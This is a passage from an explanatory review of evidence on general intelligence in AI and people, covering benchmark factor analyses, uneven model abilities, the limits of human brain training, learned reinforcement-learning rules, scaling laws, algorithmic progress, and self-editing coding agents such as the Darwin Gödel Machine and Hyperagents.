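Researchers have applied the same statistics to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, in place of mental tests. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) did this with 591 models. Later analyses include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which covers knowledge, coding and several kinds of paid professional work.

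| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation in scores along one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The four analyses used different methods, and Zhu counted the same model at different reasoning settings as separate models. But all four found a stronger general factor than is usual in people.

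This doesn't mean that improving one ability in a model would improve the rest. Suppose an old model scores 20 on both coding and medicine, a newer one 50 on both, and the newest 80 on both. The two scores correlate perfectly, but they could do so even if neither subject helped the other, because the developer may have added more programs and more medical textbooks to each new model's training. If the developer now trains the middle model only on coding, it might score 70 on coding and still 50 on medicine.

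Real models differ in much the same way, since later ones tend to have more data, more computing power and better training. Zhu found that release date alone accounts for about half the variation in models' scores on the main factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date, the factor accounted for 59.6 per cent of the variation that benchmarks share, down from 74.5 per cent. With only 96 entries, however, the confidence interval for this drop includes zero. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping text and that companies work to raise scores on well-known benchmarks, both of which could strengthen the correlations.

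Experiments that change one model are better evidence. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that mathematics training raised Gemma 3's mathematics scores a little but lowered its scores on 10 of 14 other tests.

The number of factors is also uncertain. Using different benchmarks and statistical rules, Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors and Aviya Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight. Zhu's main statistical test supported only one. But when Zhu hid the scores on one professional benchmark and predicted them from the other benchmarks, three factors predicted them slightly better than an overall average did, accounting for 81 per cent of the variation instead of 77. The advantage disappeared with a different type of prediction method that was less accurate overall. One number captures most of the differences between these models, though probably not all of them.

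Developers have long improved nearly everything models do by making them larger and pretraining them on more text, and Ilić and Gignac's factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of weights. But these changes give models more knowledge of every subject, so the broad improvement isn't evidence of transfer.

### Uneven ability within one model

Models can also be far better at some tasks than at others that people find easier. They have reached gold-medal level in the world finals of a university programming contest and helped make verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on much simpler questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming.

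The test has 136 groups of four similar questions. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answers a question correctly on a single try, and how often it answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 85.8% |
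| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% |

About 73 per cent of the wrong answers were failures to see something correctly. People were more accurate on questions about pictures (84 per cent) than on those about mathematics and following rules (76 per cent). Models showed the opposite pattern, scoring 83 per cent on pictures and 98 per cent on mathematics and rules. The two groups did not answer exactly the same questions, so we can compare which kind each group found easier, but not the scores themselves.

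Letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer improved its ability in mathematics and rule-following much more than its ability with pictures. The share of groups it answered perfectly rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent for mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent for pictures.

These figures exaggerate how often models fail simple questions, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model had got wrong in their trials. On the final set of original questions, individuals were right 90.8 per cent of the time, less often than the best models. The researchers didn't ask them to give 16 correct answers in a row, and many would probably have made a mistake.

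Other tests found similar weaknesses in vision. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), accuracy at counting ranged from only 4.6 to 27.5 per cent, and no model was best at every visual ability. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on questions that require an intuitive understanding of a picture. It attributed 53 per cent to misperception, 41 per cent to wrong guesses about things the picture did not show directly, and only 5 per cent to faulty logic.

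A strong general factor and very uneven abilities can coexist, because the factor describes differences between models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first or joint first in all four parts of *Humanity's First Exam*, so it is generally better than its rivals. But like most of them, it is better at mathematics than at pictures. A system that improved itself at AI research could likewise become much better at reasoning while its vision improved slowly.

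*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that no single scale can rank minds as different as those of people and AI systems. Any overall score depends on how much weight it gives to each task, and there is no neutral way to choose the weights. The paper also points out that strange mistakes on easy tasks don't disprove great ability on other tasks.

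Their argument makes it hard to say when an AI system has reached "human level", but it is a weaker objection to the idea of a superhuman one. The choice of weights affects which side comes out ahead only when each is better at something, so a system that beat people at nearly everything would come out ahead on almost any choice. The argument does undermine the assumption that a system must be near that point because it is superhuman at mathematics or programming.

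### The no-free-lunch theorem

A more radical objection is that no learner can be better than another in general. David Wolpert (1996) proved that if every possible pattern is equally likely, all learners do equally well, on average, on cases they have not seen. He and William Macready (1997) proved a similar theorem for methods that search for the best solution to a problem. These results are known as no-free-lunch theorems.

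Suppose a light is red on Monday, green on Tuesday and red on Wednesday, and a learner has to predict its colour on Thursday. Of the 16 possible sequences of two colours over four days, two match what has happened so far, one ending in red and the other in green. If all 16 are equally likely, the learner will be right half the time whether it continues the pattern, predicts the opposite or tosses a coin.

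François Chollet, an AI researcher, appealed to the theorem in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky replied that possible patterns don't all occur equally often in the real world, and this seems right. If lights that alternate for three days continue to alternate nine times out of ten, the learner that predicts they will continue will be right 90 per cent of the time, and the one that predicts the opposite will be right 10 per cent of the time. If all patterns were equally likely, experience would be useless, and evolution would not have favoured brains that learn.

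A weaker version of the objection doesn't need all patterns to be equally likely. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, sets out the argument that a learner must favour some patterns over others to learn anything. The more strongly it favours them, the faster it learns when they occur and the worse it does when they don't, so a fast learner would do well on only a narrow range of patterns.

One reply Hall considers relies on a method devised by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. The method covers every pattern that a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Solomonoff proved that it will eventually find any such pattern. No computer can run the method exactly, but Hall sees no fixed limit to how closely one could approximate it. A good approximation might still need impractical amounts of time or data, so this is a better argument that a general learner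 is possible than that it would be fast.

Hall finds another reply more convincing. Each scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, but scientists collectively have kept learning, including about things our ancestors never encountered, and an AI system could imitate a whole scientific community. This is good evidence against a fixed ceiling but weaker evidence of transfer, because scientists made progress by training specialists and running new experiments in each field.

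### Intelligence as many tools

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a self-improving system would have a single general ability to improve. In a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*, he imagined someone who discovers a theory of "betterness", uses it to improve himself and the theory, and after a few rounds can make everything around him much better. The story sounds absurd because no single thing makes people healthier, companies more efficient and marriages happier. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is a similar word for being better at mental tasks.

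In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson described intelligence as a large collection of tools, none of them fully general. He expected the more specific tools to provide most of the value in minds, as they do in industry. His book *The Age of Em*, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), adds that many separate parts of the brain seem to contribute to each task, which would explain why people's scores on different tests correlate. This is much the same idea as overlapping processes. A reader commented that the studies Hanson cites are weaker than his assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

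People who expect an intelligence explosion often cite chimpanzees in reply. Human brains are much like chimpanzee brains, yet people can do physics, law and engineering, which suggests that a few modest changes produced a very general ability. Hanson agrees that the changes were modest but thinks their main effect was to let people share what they learned. On his account, people can do so much because each generation inherited a bigger collection of tools.

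Language models are a more direct test of Hanson's view, and they are partly evidence against it. In the same interview, he thought that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Since then, the same basic procedure of pretraining on text and further training by reward has produced models that can write programs, answer medical questions and do advanced mathematics. Developers did not have to invent a new kind of learner for each subject, so the procedure is far more general than one would expect if he were right.

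His view is more accurate about what the procedure teaches, since extra training in one subject produces limited gains in others. A general way of learning can still teach a model fairly specific skills.

Even if Hanson is right about the tools, AI systems might still improve at nearly everything. Economies grow through many small inventions, most of them useful in only one industry. Thousands of copies of an AI researcher could each work on a different tool, and skill at one would not need to transfer to the others. The time, data and computing power that each tool requires would limit them.

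## People cannot rebuild what they learn with

People can't change their brain's size or learning rule. They also can't run a well-controlled experiment on themselves. To find out whether they learn French faster from conversation or from a textbook, someone might try each for a year. But they would start the second year already knowing some French, so they would learn little from the comparison. A developer can make two identical copies of a language model, train them in different ways on the same text and keep whichever learned more.

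### How small a training course is

A 20-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had 116,800 waking hours. A 20-hour course adds 0.017 per cent to that. The training in the original dual n-back experiment was even shorter, at about 8 hours (25 minutes a day for 19 days).

Practice usually brings large gains at first and smaller ones later. Suppose each doubling of practice raises a skill by one standard deviation, or 15 points on an IQ-like scale. Someone who has spent one hour on an n-back exercise and then trains for 20 more has doubled their practice 4.4 times, so their score on the exercise rises by 66 points. But people have used their attention and memory all their lives. Even if only one waking hour in a hundred counts as serious practice, a 20-year-old has already had 1,168 hours of it. Another 20 hours is 0.025 of a doubling, which would raise their attention and memory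 by about 0.4 points.

These numbers are made up, but they give the same result as the trials, with a huge gain on the exercise and almost none elsewhere. The small amount of training can't be the whole explanation, though, because more practice of the same kind still leaves the learner with the same brain. Steve Faloon practised remembering digits for more than 230 hours, and his memory for letters was still ordinary when the researchers tested it. Extra years of school provide thousands of hours, but they seem to improve separate skills more than general ability.

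Language models' later training is also often short compared with their pretraining. But a developer with enough money can make the later training as long as they like, or start again with a bigger model.

### Why evolution has left few cheap improvements

If a simple change could make people better at learning in general, it is puzzling that evolution hasn't already made it. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, call this the evolutionary optimality challenge and apply it to drugs and other ways of enhancing people. If a slight change in brain chemistry improved memory without any drawback, ancestors who had it would probably have left more children, and nearly everyone would have it by now. Since we don't, the change probably has a drawback that we haven't noticed.

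Stimulant drugs are an example. Randall, Shneerson and File (2005) found that modafinil, which keeps people awake and alert, improved the test performance of students with lower IQs but not of those with higher IQs. One explanation is that attention can be too strong, since someone who concentrates for longer on one approach to a problem is slower to give it up when it isn't working.

The same reasoning applies to brain training. If people could become better learners so easily, by remembering squares on a grid for a few weeks, our ancestors would have benefited from brains that already learned that well. But the argument is weak for skills that depend on recent inventions. Reading makes people much better learners, and it could not have evolved by natural selection because writing is only about 5,000 years old.

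Bostrom and Sandberg describe three situations in which people could improve on evolution:

- **The costs have changed.** The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, which was expensive when food was scarce. A baby's head also had to fit through the birth canal. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have made larger brains more affordable.
- **People want something different.** Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which need not include a talent for algebra.
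- **Natural selection could not get there.** Living cells can't make silicon chips. Selection also works through small steps, each of which has to be useful, and it is slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population.

None of these helps a trainee much. Eating more, for example, doesn't give an adult a bigger brain. All three apply to AI. A data centre can use millions of times as much power as a brain, developers choose what to train a model for, and they can replace its whole design at once. The evolutionary argument therefore helps explain why people are hard to improve, but it gives little reason to expect AI systems to be.

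### Whether inherited differences show room for improvement

Studies of twins and siblings attribute about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in general intelligence to genes, according to *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026). If some people already have better brains than others, evolution can't have made every possible improvement to the human brain.

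Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, argued that human intelligence has enormous room for improvement. He estimated that about 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, most of them uncommon and slightly harmful. If each harmful variant occurs in one person in ten, the average person has 1,000 of them, with a standard deviation of about 32. Someone six standard deviations above average in intelligence, where Hsu would put the mathematician John von Neumann, has about 190 fewer than average. Someone with none would be about 32 standard deviations above average. Hsu's own figure is around 100, but his calculation leaves out how common the variants are.

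Breeders have produced changes of this size in simpler traits. After more than 100 generations of selection, high-oil and low-oil maize differed in oil content by about 32 standard deviations of the original population. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, and farm chickens lay almost one a day.

However, most of the inherited differences between people could come from harmful mutations. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* quotes Katja Grace of AI Impacts making this point. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, so people would vary even if the undamaged brain were very hard to improve.

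Genetic studies partly support this. Van den Berg and colleagues report that rare variants that disable certain genes lower intelligence scores by about 0.25 to 1 standard deviation, while common variants usually change them by less than 0.1. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* reports that disabling a gene tends to lower fluid intelligence more if natural selection has acted more strongly against broken copies of it.

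Hsu's calculation also starts from a very rough estimate of the number of variants, because the noise in his data was larger than the effect he was measuring. He assumes that removing the thousandth harmful variant helps as much as removing the first, although nobody has ever lived without these variants. There is probably some room for improvement, perhaps a great deal, but a course can't achieve it because training can't change people's genes.

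### How DiscoRL learns a learning rule

In AI, researchers can change the learning rule directly or have a computer search for a better one. A team at Google DeepMind used such a search for reinforcement learning (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). Their system, DiscoRL, trains many agents, which are programs that choose actions in an environment such as a video game.

1. Each agent is a neural network that plays its own game. At each moment it produces a probability for every possible action and a set of predictions. Human designers normally decide what an agent should predict, such as its future score, but DiscoRL leaves some of the predictions without any fixed meaning.
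2. A second network, the meta-network, takes in a short stretch of play, including the agent's outputs, its rewards and whether the game ended. It produces targets for what the agent's outputs should have been, and the agent's weights change to bring its outputs closer to them.
3. All the agents share the meta-network, so it is their common learning rule. Its weights are random at first, and the agents learn almost nothing useful.
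4. After a series of these updates, the system measures how well the agents play. It calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected their results, makes the changes that would have helped and repeats the process.
5. When the search ends, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch in other environments.

The calculation in step 4 is an application of the chain rule from calculus. If η is one weight in the meta-network, θ is one weight in an agent and J is the agent's reward, then

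∂J/∂η = ∂J/∂θ × ∂θ/∂η.

Suppose raising η by 0.01 would have made θ 0.02 higher after the agent's updates, and each 0.1 added to θ earns 5 more points. Raising η by 0.01 would then have earned one more point, so the system raises η. It does this calculation for all the weights together and averages the results over many agents, so it favours changes that help in many games.

Oh and colleagues ran the search twice. The first search used 57 Atari video games and produced a rule called Disco57. The second used the same games plus two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30, and produced Disco103. The table combines their account with results from *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the paper.

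| Environment | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games | Used in the search; beat all published hand-designed rules | Used in the search; about as good |
| ProcGen, games with randomly generated levels | Unseen; beat published methods | Used in the search; better |
| Crafter, a survival game | Unseen; competitive | Unseen; human level |
| NetHack, a complex dungeon game | Unseen; third place in a 2021 competition ranking | Unseen; better |
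| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Unseen; below Disco103 | Unseen; close to the best published method |

On Atari, Disco57 averaged 13.86 over the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1.

The new agents began with random weights, so they could not bring any knowledge of Atari to NetHack, and only the way they learned carried over. This is a gain in learning ability itself, which the experiments on people mostly failed to produce.

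This generality is still limited. People designed the agents' networks and the procedure that adjusts the meta-network, and most of the evidence comes from games in which the agent picks from a fixed list of actions. It is also uncertain whether variety made Disco103 better, because that search used more agents (206 instead of 128) and nearly twice as much computing (2,048 chip cores for 60 hours instead of 1,024 for 64).

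### How far learned rules work outside their training

Learned rules used to transfer poorly. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to adjust the weights of other networks. It worked on somewhat larger networks than those it had trained on, but failed when the researchers changed the mathematical function inside each unit. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced DiscoRL's forerunner, which learned its rule mainly in simple grid worlds and could then train agents on Atari games. But *Discovered Policy Optimisation* reported that rules learned with so little human guidance had not yet beaten hand-designed ones. Even in 2025, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues) noted that reinforcement learning algorithms often transfer poorly to new environments, and that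 learning a new algorithm can take thousands of chip-months of computing.

In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) used DiscoRL's method to test whether the environments need to resemble anything people care about. He replaced the human-designed games with 16 games whose rules and rewards came from random neural networks. He then used the learned rule to train new agents on those 16 games, four similar ones and six that people had designed. The learned rule beat its untrained starting version on all 26.

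The table shows average scores on the human-designed games. Higher is better, and DQN is a well-known hand-designed rule published in 2015.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
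| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN did worse than DQN on all six, and its results were unreliable. On Space Invaders, three of its five agents scored 271 to 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34. GREMLIN had far less training than Disco103, so a longer search might do better.

The Disco103 column is more surprising because the last four games are Atari games that were part of the search that produced it, yet it lost to DQN on two of them and hardly learned Breakout at all. Gaspard's agents were much smaller than DeepMind's and received the contents of the game's memory instead of pictures. He also used the same training settings for all the learned rules, which may not have suited Disco103. Still, a rule that works well in new games can do badly in a game from its own search when the agent changes.

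In *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a language model instead rewrites the code of an existing learning algorithm. It first changes one part at a time, such as how the algorithm measures its errors, and then several parts together. The system trains agents with each new version and keeps the versions that do best. It improved average results on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm.

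Li and colleagues tested four of the programs, each developed on one simulated walking or running task, on eight other tasks. Three programs improved results on six or seven of the eight, but the fourth did so on only two. It changed its behaviour after fixed numbers of training steps, which suited its original task but not the rest. The other three adjusted themselves according to how much of the training had passed or how large recent errors were. The separate searches also kept finding the same improvement. With one algorithm, the best program for 16 of the 17 tasks reduced the influence of unusually large errors.

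These results fit the evidence on skills better than they fit the idea of an all-purpose learner. A learning rule can be useful far beyond the tasks that produced it, and more so if it avoids details specific to those tasks, but it still works only on a limited range of tasks.

### Why larger models improve at many tasks at once

Language models have gained more from growing than from any new learning rule found in this way. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), also at DeepMind, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that their results fitted the formula

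L = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28.

L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is its number of weights, and D is the amount of training text. A and B are constants, and E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data became. Doubling the number of weights reduces the second term by 21 per cent, and doubling the text reduces the third by 18 per cent.

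Prediction error falls in many subjects at once because the training text covers many subjects. Predicting the next word in a chemistry paper requires some chemistry, and predicting the next line of a program requires some programming. A small model can store little beyond the most common patterns, such as grammar and famous facts. A larger model can also store rarer patterns, and more text provides more examples of them.

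As with other gains from pretraining, this isn't evidence of transfer between subjects. But larger models are also better learners in at least one sense. Tom Brown and colleagues (2020) compared GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, with smaller versions of it and found that the larger models generally gained more from a few worked examples of a task in the prompt. Nobody can double the number of neurons in a student's brain to test whether the student learns faster.

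### How much algorithmic progress depends on scale

Developers also look for algorithms that get more out of the same computing power. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates in which the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing power needed to match a level other models have already reached falls much faster, by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some assumptions could alter such estimates almost tenfold.

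If these gains came from algorithms that help at every scale, an AI system could keep improving its successors without more computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, tests whether they did. By an earlier estimate, algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed important innovations from small models one by one to measure each one's contribution. Together these accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations in the literature for less than another tenfold, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

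Much of the missing gain appears only in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain that the researchers could reconstruct at 2023 levels of computing. First, developers replaced LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time, with transformers, which can process a whole passage together during training. Second, Hoffmann and colleagues discovered that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on.

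The 88 per cent is measured on a logarithmic scale because efficiency gains multiply. If the total gain were 1,000-fold, these two changes would contribute about 440-fold and everything else about 2.3-fold.

Such gains can look like a series of inventions. Suppose a transformer needs half as much computing as an LSTM to do equally well when both are small, but a fiftieth as much when both are large. As developers build larger models each year, the measured advantage rises from twofold to fiftyfold, although nobody has invented anything since the first year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent progress would have been much smaller if computing had not grown.

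The 88 per cent is extrapolated from small experiments to much larger models, so it may be far from the true figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also considered whether algorithmic progress depends on scale, but had too little data to test this in detail. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. Among leading models, computing grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic improvements made training 7.5 times more efficient. Developers' own techniques varied much more, with up to a 61-fold difference in the computing needed to reach the same ability.

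Epoch AI suggests that most of the progress may have come from better training data. If so, the progress is less general than a better learning rule would have brought, because cleaner mathematics text mainly helps with mathematics. That would also explain why catching up is easier than leading, since a developer who is behind can train on text written by stronger models.

### Whether AI design will run out of cheap improvements

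Bostrom and Sandberg's question also applies to AI design. If a simple change would make models learn better without a downside, why hasn't a developer already made it? So far, often because nobody had thought of it. Developers have had little time to look, since the transformer dates from 2017, whereas evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve brains. But this explanation becomes less plausible as more people and AI systems search for improvements.

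In RLDiscover, Li and colleagues ran their search twice on nine movement tasks, starting once from their own basic version of an algorithm and once from a stronger public version. The median improvement was 20.1 per cent from the basic version and 2.6 per cent from the stronger one. On a task with a simulated running animal, the search raised the basic version's score from 5,094 to 9,054, still below the public version's starting score of 11,002, which the search raised by only 0.6 per cent. Much of the gain from the basic version came from improvements equivalent to ones that people had already made.

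*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* analyses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest with a similar history. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same eight chips, so more computing power can't explain the gains. They cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about 3 minutes in January 2025, but by the end of 2025 the record had fallen only to around 2 minutes. The early gains show that small models had plenty of room for improvement, though some of the tricks may work only in the contest.

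As in evolution, new opportunities also appear when conditions change. A design that was wasteful on 2012 computers may be the best one on 2026 computers, so growth in computing power can create new easy improvements after developers have used up the old ones. If computing power grew more slowly, fewer would appear. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* therefore predicts that progress among leading models will slow if it has to rely more on algorithms.

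The search also takes more computation. Li and colleagues estimated that fully testing 230 candidate programs would take about 1,330 hours of chip time, and they reduced this to about 87 by giving most candidates only a short trial. They acknowledge that a short trial can reject a program that starts slowly but would eventually have done best. For language models, a full test can require a whole pretraining run. Developers therefore try most ideas on small models first, but at that size the transformer's advantage would have looked much smaller than it turned out to be.

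## AI systems that rewrite how they improve themselves

DiscoRL found a learning rule that worked in new games, but its designers ran the search, and the agents that used the rule had no part in finding it. A student who learns how to study, by contrast, improves their own learning. The closest AI counterpart to this student is a program that edits its own code, including the code that decides what to edit next. If changes to that decision-making code also helped with new kinds of task, the program would have become a better learner.

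### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which is a language model in a simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeats four steps:

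1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. A model examines the logs of the parent's attempts at programming problems and proposes one new feature. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming problems, and more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

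Keeping weaker agents was useful. Twice on the path to the best agent, a new version scored lower than its parent but later led to a better one. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, one bad change could hold back every later version.

After 80 rounds, the system solved 50 per cent of the problems it was given from SWE-bench, a set of real faults in software projects, up from 20 per cent at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share solved rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language model's weights never changed. The improvements were in the scaffold, and included an editing tool that could replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and a routine that tried a problem several times and had a model choose the best attempt.

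Some of the gains carried over to problems the system had not practised. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent developed on Polyglot. But the best agent from the Polyglot run scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 20 per cent for the starting agent. SWE-bench problems can require changes to several files, while most Polyglot exercises need only one, so practice on the harder problems may have covered most of what the easier ones needed. Fu and colleagues found hints of a similar asymmetry in memory training.

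The improved scaffold also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the original scaffold solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench problems and the improved one solved 59.5 per cent.

### Why the gains feed back only in coding

An agent in this system improves itself by programming, so an agent that programs better should also be better at producing the next agent. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent do all the editing, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the later agents were better editors than the original.

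Most other tasks lack this link, so an agent that learned to write better poems would be no better at editing its own code. A second team led by Zhang ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on two tasks outside ordinary programming (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Hyperagents*). One was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. The other was to write a reward function, a formula that scores the behaviour of a simulated four-legged robot while it learns to move. Agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, and the final test was to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible.

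The median test score over five runs was 0.0 on both tasks, partly because the system had a fixed, human-written instruction to look for ways to improve its coding. When the researchers rewrote that instruction for the new tasks, the scores rose to 0.590 and 0.348. The system could improve at tasks other than coding, but only after people changed how it tried to improve.

### An improver that can edit itself

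A hyperagent is a program with two parts. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent, or improver, edits the program. The improver has access to earlier versions and their scores, and it can change any of the code, including its own. Its initial instruction is simply to modify any part of the program.

With this design, the median score rose from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review, where a reviewing program written by people scored 0.630. On the robot task, it rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the researchers kept the original improver, the system reached only 0.0 on paper review and 0.213 on the robot task. Hyperagents' automatic edits to the improver therefore helped a good deal, but the results were not significantly better than those of the Darwin Gödel Machine with an instruction that people had rewritten by hand.

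An improver could achieve this by learning only about papers and robots. To find out whether it had learned something more general, Zhang and colleagues defined a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. They freeze an improver, give it a task agent and let it produce up to k new ones. Then

imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent.

The best agent is chosen using a separate set of problems, so that it can't be picked for a lucky score on the test itself. The imp@50 score measures the gain an improver produces, however good or bad the task agent was at the start. If the starting agent scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.55, imp@50 is 0.35.

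The researchers took one hyperagent from each of five runs on paper review and robot rewards. They chose those whose descendants had improved most, giving less weight to gains that took more generations. They then moved these hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems as incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct. They also tried moving only one of a hyperagent's two parts and using the original version of the other.

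| Part moved to mathematics grading | Median imp@50 over five runs | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the improver. Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine, even with its rewritten instruction, had a median imp@50 of 0.0 when the researchers moved them in the same way. Human learning-to-learn programmes have rarely produced such a clear result on a new subject.

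### A head start on mathematics grading

The size of the gain is misleading. The original task agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the score didn't measure how well the model could grade mathematics. Random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.25, since there are four possible grades. A single carefully written grading prompt scored 0.670. The transferred improvers therefore turned an agent with unusable answers into one almost as good as a prompt that a person could write.

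Even so, the original improver mostly failed to fix the format in 50 attempts, while all five transferred improvers got far past that point. They were better at finding and fixing what was wrong, which is useful on many tasks.

In a longer experiment, the researchers gave the system 200 rounds and let the improver keep editing itself. It reached a median of 0.640 when it started from transferred hyperagents and 0.610 when it started from the original agent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience gave the system a head start, but there is no good evidence that it raised the level the system could eventually reach. Such an effect might have been hard to see on this task, because both versions used the same underlying model and may have been close to the best that model could do.

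Zhang and colleagues also had a transferred improver work on the hand-written grading program. After 200 rounds, the program's test score had risen from 0.670 to 0.700, and its score on the full set of grading problems from 0.561 to 0.601. So the system can improve a program that already works. But they did not report the same experiment with an untransferred improver, so the earlier practice may not have contributed to these gains.

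### What the improvers had learned

The underlying models were frozen here too, so only the improvers' strategy and record-keeping changed. Several improvers built a log of every version's scores and a file of notes for later versions to read. According to one set of notes, version 55 judged 63 per cent of papers correctly but rejected too many good ones, while version 64 was slightly less accurate but better balanced. By version 66, accuracy had fallen to 52 per cent because the agent was accepting 94 per cent of papers. In the notes, the improver attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous version and planned to combine version 55's strictness with version 64's balance.

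Keeping such records helps with any task, but a system can start keeping them only once, just as a student can switch from rereading to self-testing only once.

The theory that people learn skills in pieces could also explain the transfer. Paper review and mathematics grading are quite different tasks for a task agent, but an improver does much the same job in both cases, reading scores, looking through logs and editing a Python program. The apparent far transfer between subjects may therefore be near transfer between two very similar editing jobs. That would still be valuable, since developers can turn many tasks into programs with scores.

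It is less certain that the notes caused the gains. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) points out that a better final score can't show whether any particular edit addressed the failure that prompted it. It describes an experiment in which automatic improvement of prompts worked about as well with deliberately wrong answers as with right ones, apparently because most of the improvement came from generic advice and picking the best version. In the mathematics test, both the original and the transferred improvers could pick the best of 50 versions, so selection alone can't explain the difference between them. But the researchers matched the number of attempts, not the computing power, and a transferred improver could make more calls to the model per attempt.

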